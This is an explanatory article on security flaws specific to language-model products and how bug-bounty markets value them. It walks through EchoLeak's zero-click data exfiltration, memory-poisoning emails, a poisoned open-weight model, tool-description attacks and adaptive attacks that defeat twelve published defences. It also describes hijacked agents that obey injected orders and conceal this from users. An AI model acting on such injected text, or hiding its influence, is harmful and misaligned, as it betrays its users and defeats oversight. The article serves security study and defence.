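# Security vulnerabilities created by language model components, and what they are worth

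## What is a vulnerability, and who pays for one?

A software vulnerability is a defect that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid, such as reading another person's mail or running a program on somebody else's computer. People have bought and sold knowledge of these defects for decades. Companies reward outsiders who report them, brokers resell them to governments, and each recognised defect gets a number in a public catalogue. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have brought new kinds of defect. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A jailbreak is input with which a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Both occur only in products that contain a language model, and they fit poorly into the existing trade.

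### The life of an ordinary bug

Most bugs have nothing to do with security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker can exploit to do harm, one that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker, or vendor, does not yet know about or has no fix for.

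A vulnerability can be hard to exploit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that an attacker may be unable to turn an input that crashes a program into an exploit, and that an exploit that works in a test setup may still fail against a well-defended target.

One example is a small bug in curl, a free program that fetches data from internet addresses and is built into many other applications. Users of curl can keep their logins in a file called .netrc. Suppose the file holds a password for Alice's account on some server but has no entry for Bob. If the user asked curl to connect to that server as Bob without giving a password, curl could use Alice's. According to the project's public advisory, *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), every version from 8.11.1 to 8.20.0 had the flaw.

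Joshua Rogers of Aisle Research reported it on 14 May 2026 through HackerOne, a platform that receives security reports for software makers. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, had described how the project handles such reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. At the time, a team of seven maintainers was getting three or four reports a week and quickly dismissed most of them because they identified no security problem. When a report looks sound, the team questions the reporter and runs any code that came with the report. The team and the reporter then agree on the flaw's severity and write a first patch together, partly to make sure they understand the problem.

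Rogers's report survived this. curl is authorised to issue CVE numbers for its own products, and it reserved one on 19 May, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), a copy of the catalogue entry. Stefan Eissing, a maintainer, wrote the patch. On 17 June the team alerted a mailing list for people who package open-source operating systems, so they could prepare their own updates. On 24 June, forty-one days after the report, curl released version 8.21.0 with the fix and published the advisory, which names the faulty versions and credits Rogers and Eissing. The catalogue entry went public on 3 July.

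The fix then had to reach the machines that run curl, and anyone who has not installed an update still has the bug. OSV's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, links to downstream entries from Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu and a dozen or so other suppliers. The entry lists a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, "Critical", although curl's own team rates the flaw Low.

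Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a vulnerability first and the public later. The amount of secrecy depends on the danger. curl now asks people to report Low and Medium severity problems directly on its public bug tracker, and keeps only High and Critical ones private. It merges the fixes for those into its public source code no more than 48 hours before the release, because a public fix gives readers a hint about what was wrong. Google goes further with Chrome and may withhold the details of a bug until most users have the update.

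### Three kinds of buyer

Rogers got credit in the advisory but no money from curl. The project had closed its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) attributes the closure to a flood of AI-generated reports.

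Many vendors do pay for reports of vulnerabilities. In the release notes for Chrome 152, Google (2026) lists a $25,000 payment to a reporter called Goodluck for a critical flaw, reported on 27 March 2026, in which the browser's graphics code kept using a piece of memory after releasing it. Google was paying for the chance to fix the flaw before somebody used it against Chrome's users. To fix a flaw, a vendor needs evidence of it, but doesn't need an exploit that is ready to use in an attack. Microsoft asks for clear steps to reproduce the problem, code that demonstrates it and a detailed analysis, and offers higher awards for reports that include them.

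Money seems to influence the people who look for bugs. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines Google's decision in July 2024 to raise the top rewards in one of its programmes by up to 200 percent. The programme then received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of roughly 37 percent. The authors do not claim firm evidence that the higher rewards caused the overall increase. They are more confident about the increase in valuable bugs, which came from both veterans and a few very productive newcomers.

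Exploit brokers, by contrast, buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, for secret use. The highest prices, which run into millions of dollars for a modern phone, go to what Pesoli and colleagues call exploit chains, which combine several vulnerabilities and techniques to take control of a device. Buyers pay most for a chain that works remotely, needs no click from the owner, keeps control of the device and is unlikely to be noticed. They also pay for exclusivity. An exploit keeps its full value only while the vendor doesn't know about the bug, so the kind of report that Google finds useful would ruin the bug for a broker.

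Criminals buy vulnerabilities to make money. Oyama and colleagues use a model from an earlier paper by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which an attacker weighs the illicit gain, minus the legal risk of getting caught, against the effort of searching. The attacker looks only for severe bugs because minor ones earn almost nothing. Criminals can also break in without exploiting a vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20 percent of cases, through abused login details in 22 percent and through phishing in 16 percent. Presumably no criminal pays more for an exploit than a stolen password for the same system would cost. Criminals also don't need a zero-day when an old bug still works on machines that haven't been updated.

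One defect can therefore have several prices at once. Pesoli and colleagues write the price of any such good as P = f(U, S, X, R, A), where U is its usefulness to the buyer, S its scarcity, X its exclusivity and the operational demands on it, R the legal and disclosure risk, and A the available substitutes. They do not specify f, so the formula cannot predict a price, but it is a handy checklist. A vendor can set X close to zero, while a broker may be paying mostly for X.

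### Why only the first reporter gets paid

If several people report the same issue, Microsoft pays for the first eligible submission and treats the rest as duplicates, though a later reporter who adds something new may get a partial award. An outsider can also collect the bounty for a bug that Microsoft's own staff had already found but not yet fixed. Such reports used to earn 10 percent of the usual award, on the reasoning that Microsoft learned nothing new from them. Microsoft (2019) announced the change, having decided that it was also worth paying to learn what outsiders can find.

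A bounty programme would be hard to run without a rule like this. A second report of the same bug gives the vendor nothing more to fix, and if every report earned the reward, a finder could have ten friends submit the same bug. The rule also pushes researchers to report quickly, which helps the vendor because attackers may be close to finding the bug too.

Oyama and colleagues model this as a race. Say n researchers and m attackers are looking for severe bugs, s people in all, and each researcher puts in effort α and each attacker effort μ. A given researcher's chance of reaching a bug first is then

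P = (s − 1)α / (s[(n − 1)α + mμ]).

If all s searchers work equally hard, each has a 1/s chance of success, so with eight researchers and two attackers each has one chance in ten. If the two attackers double their effort, a researcher's chance falls to about 8 percent. The researcher weighs that chance of a reward against the cost of the search, which the vendor does not refund. A higher bounty draws more effort from researchers, and in the original model this lowers the attackers' chance of success because both sides are searching for the same bugs.

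All of this depends on being able to tell when two reports concern the same bug, which is usually possible for ordinary code. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's reviewers pass the issues in a report to the product teams and mark them as duplicates when they share an underlying problem. The CVE Program likewise tells those who assign its numbers to consider whether two flaws can be fixed independently. If one code change fixes the crashes described in two reports, the vendor has one bug and owes one reward, even if the crashes are quite different.

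Reading the reports costs money as well. If a vendor receives 100 reports, spends two hours on each at $100 an hour, and finds five genuine, it has spent $4,000 per genuine vulnerability before paying any rewards. AI tools have made this worse by making reports easier to write. Bugcrowd, another reporting platform, reported a 334 percent rise in its queue over three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues. Several programmes have responded by demanding proof. Since May 2026, GitHub, which hosts software projects, has required a working demonstration of every bug that researchers report to its own programme. This requirement makes sense for a bug that behaves the same way on the reviewer's machine as on the researcher's.

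### How an application uses a language model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. In a product built on a model, such as an assistant that answers questions about a user's email, everything other than this computation is ordinary software.

Before each reply, the assistant's software gathers the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions; the user's question and the earlier conversation; and the emails, which other people wrote. The software joins these into one sequence of tokens and places it in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give the system prompt priority. But the model runs the same computation over every token, whether the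 developer or a stranger wrote it.

The model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it produces a list of probabilities, and the software normally samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again. Because every token depends on the ones before it, a single different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. If the model gives a 95 percent probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 5 percent to one that leads to compliance, it will refuse the same request about nineteen times in twenty and comply the other time. Developers can reduce this randomness, but people using a finished chatbot usually can't.

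Many applications also give the model tools, which are actions the developer describes to it in text, such as searching the mailbox or sending a message. When the model produces a request in the right format, the surrounding software carries it out and puts the result into the context window, where the model reads it like everything else. A model that can act this way is called an agent. It generally acts with the user's permissions, so an email assistant can send mail in the user's name.

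Some assistants also have stored memory. The software saves notes from one conversation and inserts them into the context window of later ones, so a sentence saved from a web page in March can affect an answer in June.

Finally, most people use hosted models, which run on the vendor's computers. The vendor can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or add a filter at any time, and users may not notice because they don't have to install anything. Some vendors let developers stay on a dated version of a model, but only for as long as the vendor keeps it running. By contrast, anyone who has a copy of curl 8.20.0 can run it and reproduce the bug for as long as they like.

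### What the ordinary trade takes for granted

People who trade in vulnerabilities ordinarily assume that a defect can be fixed. Eissing could change curl's code so that it stopped choosing the wrong password, without taking away anything users wanted. The project's policy is "We fix all known bugs", which is reasonable only if known bugs can be fixed. Bounties also depend on this, because a vendor that cannot repair a reported defect has paid only to learn that it exists.

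The trade also rests on the assumption that a fix permanently removes the defect. Version 8.21.0 does not have the password bug, and rewording the command will not bring it back. Old copies stay vulnerable, but their number falls as people update, and a broker's stock of vulnerabilities loses value. Oyama and colleagues make the same assumption in their race, where once an attacker exploits a bug, the vendor finds and patches it, and researchers can no longer earn a reward for it.

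Reviewers and buyers assume that a defect will work again when someone repeats the steps. For example, curl 8.20.0 fails in the same way whenever it is given the same .netrc file and address. A reviewer who has never met the reporter can therefore check the claim in minutes. A government that buys an exploit relies on this too, because it may get only one chance to use it.

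## Which defects exist only because a language model is present?

Products built on language models contain many ordinary bugs, which programmers can fix permanently and reviewers can reproduce, as with the password bug in curl. A replacement test helps identify the defects that exist only because a language model is present. These defects would disappear if someone replaced the model with fixed code that did the same job with the same inputs and permissions, while ordinary bugs would remain.

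No fixed program can summarise an inbox as well as a language model, so the imagined replacement will be cruder. It might show the first two sentences of every unread message. It only has to handle the emails in a way that a programmer decided in advance, whatever the emails contain.

### An ordinary bug in a chatbot

Meta AI is a chatbot that also generates images. In December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security firm AppSecure, asked it for a picture, clicked the edit button and found an identifying number in the request his browser sent to Meta. When he replaced this with the number of another user's picture, Meta's server sent back that picture and its prompt (the user's written request). *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) explains that the server never checked who owned the picture. The numbers were also easy to guess, according to TechRadar's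 *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts*.

The server would still have sent one user's request to another user if Meta had used a library of stock photographs instead of an image generator, so this was an ordinary bug and Meta could treat it as one. Hodkasia reported it on 26 December 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix on 24 January 2025, confirmed a full fix on 24 April and paid him $10,000. It found no evidence of abuse.

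### Eight defects that need a model

The defects in the table below disappear, wholly or in large part, once fixed code takes the model's place.

| Defect | Attacker | Who is harmed | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection: text in an email, page or file redirects the model | The stranger who wrote the text | The user | Outsiders may not direct the user's assistant |
| Direct prompt injection: typed text overrides the developer's instructions | The user | The application's developer | The application does only what its developer set it up to do |
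| Jailbreak: the model gives a forbidden answer | The user | Possible victims of the output; the developer's reputation | The developer's limits on output |
| System prompt leakage: the model repeats its standing instructions | The user | The application's developer | The instructions are confidential |
| Training data extraction: the model recites private text from its training | The user | People who wrote the text or appear in it | Private text stays private |
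| Poisoned memory: the assistant saves a false note | A stranger, through text the assistant reads | The user, in later conversations | Outsiders may not change what the assistant remembers |
| Poisoned tool description: the account of what a tool does contains hidden orders | Whoever supplies the tool or tampers with it | The user or the user's employer | Data goes only where the user agreed to send it |
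| Invented package name: the model recommends software that does not exist, and someone registers the name | A stranger | The programmer who installs it, and that programmer's customers | Only trusted code runs on the machine |

Direct injection was named first. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published an example that worked on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The prompt told GPT-3 to translate some English text into French, but the text contained an order to ignore that instruction and write a mocking sentence, which GPT-3 did. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old flaw in programs that use databases. Such a program builds a database command by pasting in what a user typed, such as a username. If the user types part of a command instead, the database may run it.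 Developers were building GPT-3 prompts by pasting text together in much the same way.

Willison also described early attacks on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. People soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president, which a bot choosing from prepared replies could not have done. Another user got it to reveal its system prompt, which told it to be positive about remote work. This did little harm, but Willison expected that some startups' most valuable secret would be a carefully written prompt. Fixed code has no comparable tendency to reveal its own instructions. A leak is more serious if the system prompt contains a password, but putting one there is an ordinary mistake that the developer can correct.

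Indirect injection came to attention in 2023, when Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden in a web page could make a chatbot override its system's rules (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The two-sentence email program would only display the attacker's orders. How much an attacker can do through a model depends on what the model may do for its user. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026), which announces new rules for an AI bug bounty programme, sorts the damage into unauthorised reading, writing and execution. An agent following injected orders might send out private files, alter a database, or run the attacker's commands on the user's computer.

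Poisoned memory begins with an indirect injection, in which text gets the assistant to save a false note. Code without a language model could have this defect too, if its programmer let any email containing the word "remember" write to the user's file. But a programmer would have to be careless to write that rule, and could remove it.

Attackers can also manipulate an agent through the short plain-language descriptions it uses to choose tools. Many of these descriptions reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*, Microsoft warned in June 2026 that an attacker could alter a description so that the agent sends out sensitive data in a normal-looking tool call. Hard-coded software would call the tool by name and ignore the description.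 A dishonest tool could still keep any data it received, but that risk exists with all software from an untrusted source.

Training data extraction is possible because models memorise some of their training text. A user can sometimes get a model to recite a passage, which may include somebody's name and address. If a fixed program drew on a database of the same texts, its programmer could delete a record or restrict who sees it, but a model contains no such record for its developer to delete.

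An attacker can exploit invented package names without sending the model anything. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries where strangers can publish under unused names. A model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, because the name is a likely one. An attacker who notices the name can register it, upload malicious code and wait. Fixed code in place of the model would recommend only packages from its list. Part of the problem would remain, though, because attackers also register misspellings of popular packages and wait for people to mistype them.

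### Why a jailbreak is not an injection

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. Someone who owns an email assistant will therefore gladly accept protection against injected emails, whereas someone jailbreaking a chatbot is trying to get around its protections.

The two also differ in what makes the result wrong. A developer who forbids a model from explaining how to make nerve agents doesn't want it to tell anyone. An injected instruction may be harmless in itself. Users often ask their assistants to send a file to an address, and the same request becomes an attack when it comes from a stranger. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects would therefore miss many injections.

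Direct injection falls between them. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the instructions being broken are the application developer's, so even harmless output can violate them. The remote-work bot, for example, could have broken its instructions by writing a poem.

Some sources treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, but Willison separates the two. His definition of prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside the model. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's top ten for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, put jailbreaking under prompt injection. The US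 standards agency NIST has done the same, which Willison calls a misclassification. Reddy and Gujral give DAN, a role-play jailbreak for ChatGPT, as an example of prompt injection.

The broad usage has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input and one attack can include both. But it makes it hard to tell what vendors are selling, and a buyer worried about stolen email could easily end up with a filter for offensive answers. Pillar Security, itself a vendor in this field, complains about product pages that advertise protection from prompt injection without specifying which attacks are meant.

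### EchoLeak, link by link

Many real attacks combine a defect that needs a model with others that don't. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), for example, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and the files the employee can open. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, built a working exploit in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. An attacker only had to send one email, and the employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral describe the steps.

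The attacker's email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. Aim Labs managed this by wording the instructions as a request to the human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's software would search for relevant material and could put the attacker's email into the context window beside internal documents. The model would then follow the email's instructions and write the most sensitive details it could find there into a web address belonging to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the answer did not reveal that the email had influenced it.

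All the harm described so far depends on the model. An ordinary search program could also have displayed the attacker's email next to confidential files without causing harm.

To get the details out of the company, the exploit relied on ordinary features of web software. Microsoft's filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written with the address separate from the linked words. The chat window loaded images automatically, so the exploit presented the address as that of an image to make the employee's browser request it, with the secret included in the address. The browser would load images only from approved sites, so the exploit sent the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and would fetch any address it received. Teams then passed the request on to the attacker.

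Suppose fixed code replaced the model and showed the opening lines of each relevant email. An attacker could still include an image, and the filter, the browser and Teams might let the request for it through. The attacker would then learn that somebody had opened the email. But the attacker would have written the image's address before sending the email, so the address could not contain anything from the employee's files. The attack needed a component that would read the files and write a secret into a new address on the attacker's instructions, and only the model did that.

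Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known exploitation. According to Reddy and Gujral, recent changes to Copilot strip images and the problematic type of link from outside content. Measures like these block the routes by which data leaves, but the model may well still follow instructions it finds in emails. Meta, by contrast, could remove its whole defect by adding one ownership check.

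Similar combinations appeared before and after EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An injected email got the assistant to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click for the data to leave. In 2025 another team demonstrated ShadowLeak against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which could read a user's Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the stolen data left from OpenAI's side, so the user's company might see no trace of it. Willison's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) discusses another Microsoft assistant, which could email its own user without asking for approval. Images in those emails could send data out when the user opened the messages.

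Reddy and Gujral exaggerate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer, and the February 2024 flaw could already leak data after one click. The claim in their title, that EchoLeak was the first zero-click exploit of this kind, is easier to defend.

Under Willison's well-known "lethal trifecta" rule, a system is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison warns that this covers only theft, and that prompt-injected agents with tools can do worse. The rule also applies only to systems that contain a language model. An ordinary email program that loads images meets all three conditions, but a stranger's email cannot make it search the inbox for secrets.

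### Four findings from July 2026

In July 2026, four teams published work on the security of AI agents within about ten days. The replacement test gives mixed results for their findings, although Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covered them together under a headline claiming that all four had found the same flaw.

Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in the user's browser. The extension contains nine ready-made tasks that start when the user clicks a particular button, and three of them read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Manifold found that the extension did not check whether a person had clicked, so another extension with access to Anthropic's website could forge the click in six lines of code. The user still had to approve the task unless they had switched on "Act without asking". The Hacker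 News (2026) unpacked the version current in mid-July and confirmed that the flaw remained, almost two months after Manifold had reported it.

Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, which seems wrong because the attacker writes no text for the model and can only choose among nine prompts that Anthropic wrote. If a simple script, rather than Claude, read the user's mail, the forged click would still start it. The flaw appeared with all three Claude models that users could select, and The Hacker News wrote, "The bug is in the extension, not the model." According to the researchers, adding one line of code that rejects forged clicks would fix it.

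The other attack on an agent needs a model at almost every stage. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that keep notes about their users and check email for them. The attacker knows the victim's address but not which model the assistant runs on, can send only one email, and cannot see how the assistant responds. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves a false note, does not reveal this in its reply, and acts on the note in a later conversation. In the tests, one false note raised the user's daily limit for sending money to $10,000.

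Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write such emails by having it practise on a copy of a typical assistant, then tested it on 56 new cases. The full attack succeeded in 49 cases (87.5 percent) against OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4 percent) against an assistant built with Anthropic's tools and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for an attacker with one attempt, but two test conditions helped the attacker. As The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) points out, the tests began with the email already in the inbox, so nobody knows how many would have got past a spam filter. The assistant was also working in the background, and success was generally lower when a user was there to see its replies.

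Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, further trained an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, before it had been put into a product. After ten poisoned examples, it reliably wrote code with a vulnerability that let an attacker run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. The attacker in this case is whoever passes on the altered model, and the victims are programmers who use its code. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and models can lead to attackers' code running on a victim's machine.

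The replacement test gives no clear answer in this case. A criminal could cause the same harm without a language model, by distributing an ordinary code-writing program that plants the same hole. But an expert could read that program and find the instruction responsible, whereas Paxton-Fear's change is spread through the numbers that make up the model, and no one can read those in the same way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes learned behaviour, which is new, from malware inside a model's files, which runs when someone loads the model and which ordinary scanners already look for.

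PromptArmor, a firm that sells monitoring of AI products, tracked changes to the connectors that link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services such as Dropbox and Slack. From mid-May to the end of June, 931 of 2,517 connectors (37 percent) changed, according to its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*. Twenty-one that could only read data gained the ability to create, edit or delete it. A company that approved a read-only connector in May may have had one that could change its data by June, but the same could happen with any web service that widens its permissions.

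Other changes matter only because a model reads the text. Suppliers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, and 283 connectors began placing instructions directly in the model's context window. One connector instructs agents to send feedback through a particular tool whenever a result is poor, and that feedback might include the user's work. PromptArmor does not present this as malicious, but an attacker who took over a popular connector could easily use such instructions to reach many agents at once.

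So only the memory attack is prompt injection in the proper sense, and the single flaw Constantin describes is several. But in all four findings, somebody has given a model, or the software around it, the ability to act on private data or to write code that people will run.

### Is injection only an old fault?

Security engineers have long known about the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose a program on a shared computer has permission to write to the file that holds customers' bills, and also lets users choose where to save their results. A user who isn't allowed to change the billing file can name it as the place to save, and the program will overwrite it using its own permission.

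Indirect injection fits this description well. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from the firm Zenity showed how a web page could take control of the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. They asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden text on the newsletter's page instructed it to message all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. The agent did so, inviting each contact to sign up too. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* stresses that WhatsApp had no flaw. The user was logged in, and the agent used the user's access on behalf of a stranger. One could conclude that prompt injection is a confused deputy problem in which the instructions are written in natural language, and that it needs no category of its own.

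This is right about the harm. It also explains why taking permissions away from an agent helps, since a deputy with little authority has little to misuse. But the older cases have known fixes. The program in the billing example can check whether the user may write to the file. LayerX, the firm that found an earlier vulnerability in Claude for Chrome, called it a confused deputy, and Manifold's forged click is very similar. An extension can tell a forged click from a real one because the browser marks the difference.

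Programmers can also prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Willison at first hoped for a similar fix for language models, but a reader told him that one version of GPT-3 already accepted instructions and input separately and still obeyed orders in the input. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought the separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. The program in the billing example receives the user's identity and the file name as separate values and can compare them, but a language model has to work out who is asking from the same sequence of tokens that contains the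 attacker's text.

A fair objection to the replacement test is that the fault lies in the job and not in the model. A human secretary may act on a forged letter, and perhaps any assistant that takes orders in plain language and reads strangers' mail will sometimes obey the wrong person. The test works well for a narrow job, such as summarising email, because one can say what fixed code would do. That is harder for an agent whose user has told it to deal with the inbox, because the job includes acting on strangers' requests, such as accepting invitations and paying invoices. For such agents, the line between a defect and a bad decision may be blurry whether a model or a person does the work.

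The confused deputy problem describes only some of the defects in the table. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets an answer that the developer wanted to withhold, but doesn't use anyone else's permissions to get it. A model that makes up a package name does so without anyone tricking it.

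## Why are these defects hard to close?

A programmer can fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the faulty line, which stops every attack of that kind on that line. Developers of language models have only partial fixes, which either make an attack less likely to succeed or limit the damage when it does.

### How databases solved the problem

A careless programmer might build a database command by pasting a visitor's name between two quotation marks. If the visitor's text contains a quotation mark, the database reads that mark as the end of the name and may run the rest of the text as a command.

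The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills in the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. If a visitor types a command instead of a name, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. This works for every input, including new attacks, and doesn't restrict legitimate customers.

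David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 against expecting prompt injection to have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. The warning, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, responded to a mistake David C had noticed many experienced security professionals making. In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, including the CV. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have a complete remedy.

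Chat models already receive special markers showing who wrote what, but these markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatInject, an attack that imitates these markers, on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with no added defence. The attack hijacked the agent in 46 percent of cases.

Separating commands from data wouldn't stop jailbreaks, because the forbidden request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Of the repairs described below, only training and filters do much against jailbreaks, because the others limit what a stranger can do through somebody else's assistant.

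### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks that were devised without knowledge of it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods that could adapt to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their automated attacks repeat a cycle in which a program proposes attack texts, tries them on the target, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Against most of the agent defences, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates per round, based on earlier attempts and the target's responses. The team ran this search on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles emails, bookings and messages, some of which contain injections. Against other defences they used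 reinforcement learning, which also retrains the attacking model to write more texts like the successful ones.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a specially optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
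| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate classifiers that flag injections | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Another such classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a second model from repeating a secret | Evaded in every case |
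| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

Most of these defences had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1 percent for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching before they switched to the adaptive search.

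An attacker who knows how a defence works can tailor attacks to it, as happened with MELON. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising a file. If the agent still tries to take the same actions, the untrusted text must be causing them. Once the attacking program had the details of this check, it soon wrote conditional injections designed to make the agent misbehave only during the real task.

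People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 contestants competed for $20,000 in prizes and together defeated all 40 challenges. On a selection of cases that both had attempted, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending one email lacks. The search had access to a classifier's confidence scores, and contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happened. Nasr and colleagues also did not tightly limit computing power, and they warn that the rates aren't comparable across defences. A rate of 96 percent therefore means that somebody who can practise will probably find a malicious email that works, not that 96 of every 100 will. Attackers can often practise on a similar assistant at home, as the team behind the false-memory attack of July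 2026 did.

All twelve defences are meant to stop the model from being fooled or to detect when it has been. None limits what a fooled model can do, so the results are not evidence against defences that work that way.

### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI trains models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from web pages and files comes last. One of its open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, has this training. In tests by He and colleagues, five fixed attacks still hijacked it in an average of 47 percent of AgentDojo test cases. A search that tried up to 248 texts per case succeeded in 37 cases out of 40. Many attacks clearly succeed despite the training, but the tests didn't include a copy of the model without it, so the results don't measure how much it helped.

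Developers can also collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them, but a larger collection does not always give a better defence. In one test, He and colleagues used two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer managed 33 percent and 4,282. The team trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's collection in 19 tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

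Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that the bigger collection had produced the weaker agent in three of four tests. That is accurate, but the four tests are weaker evidence than they sound. They cover only two models and two ways of training, and apart from the gap between 19 and 11, the results differ by one or two tasks out of 40. For one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's collection was only 7 percent larger than RL-Hammer's, so those two tests barely measure the effect of size. Zorz also notes that the team had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them.

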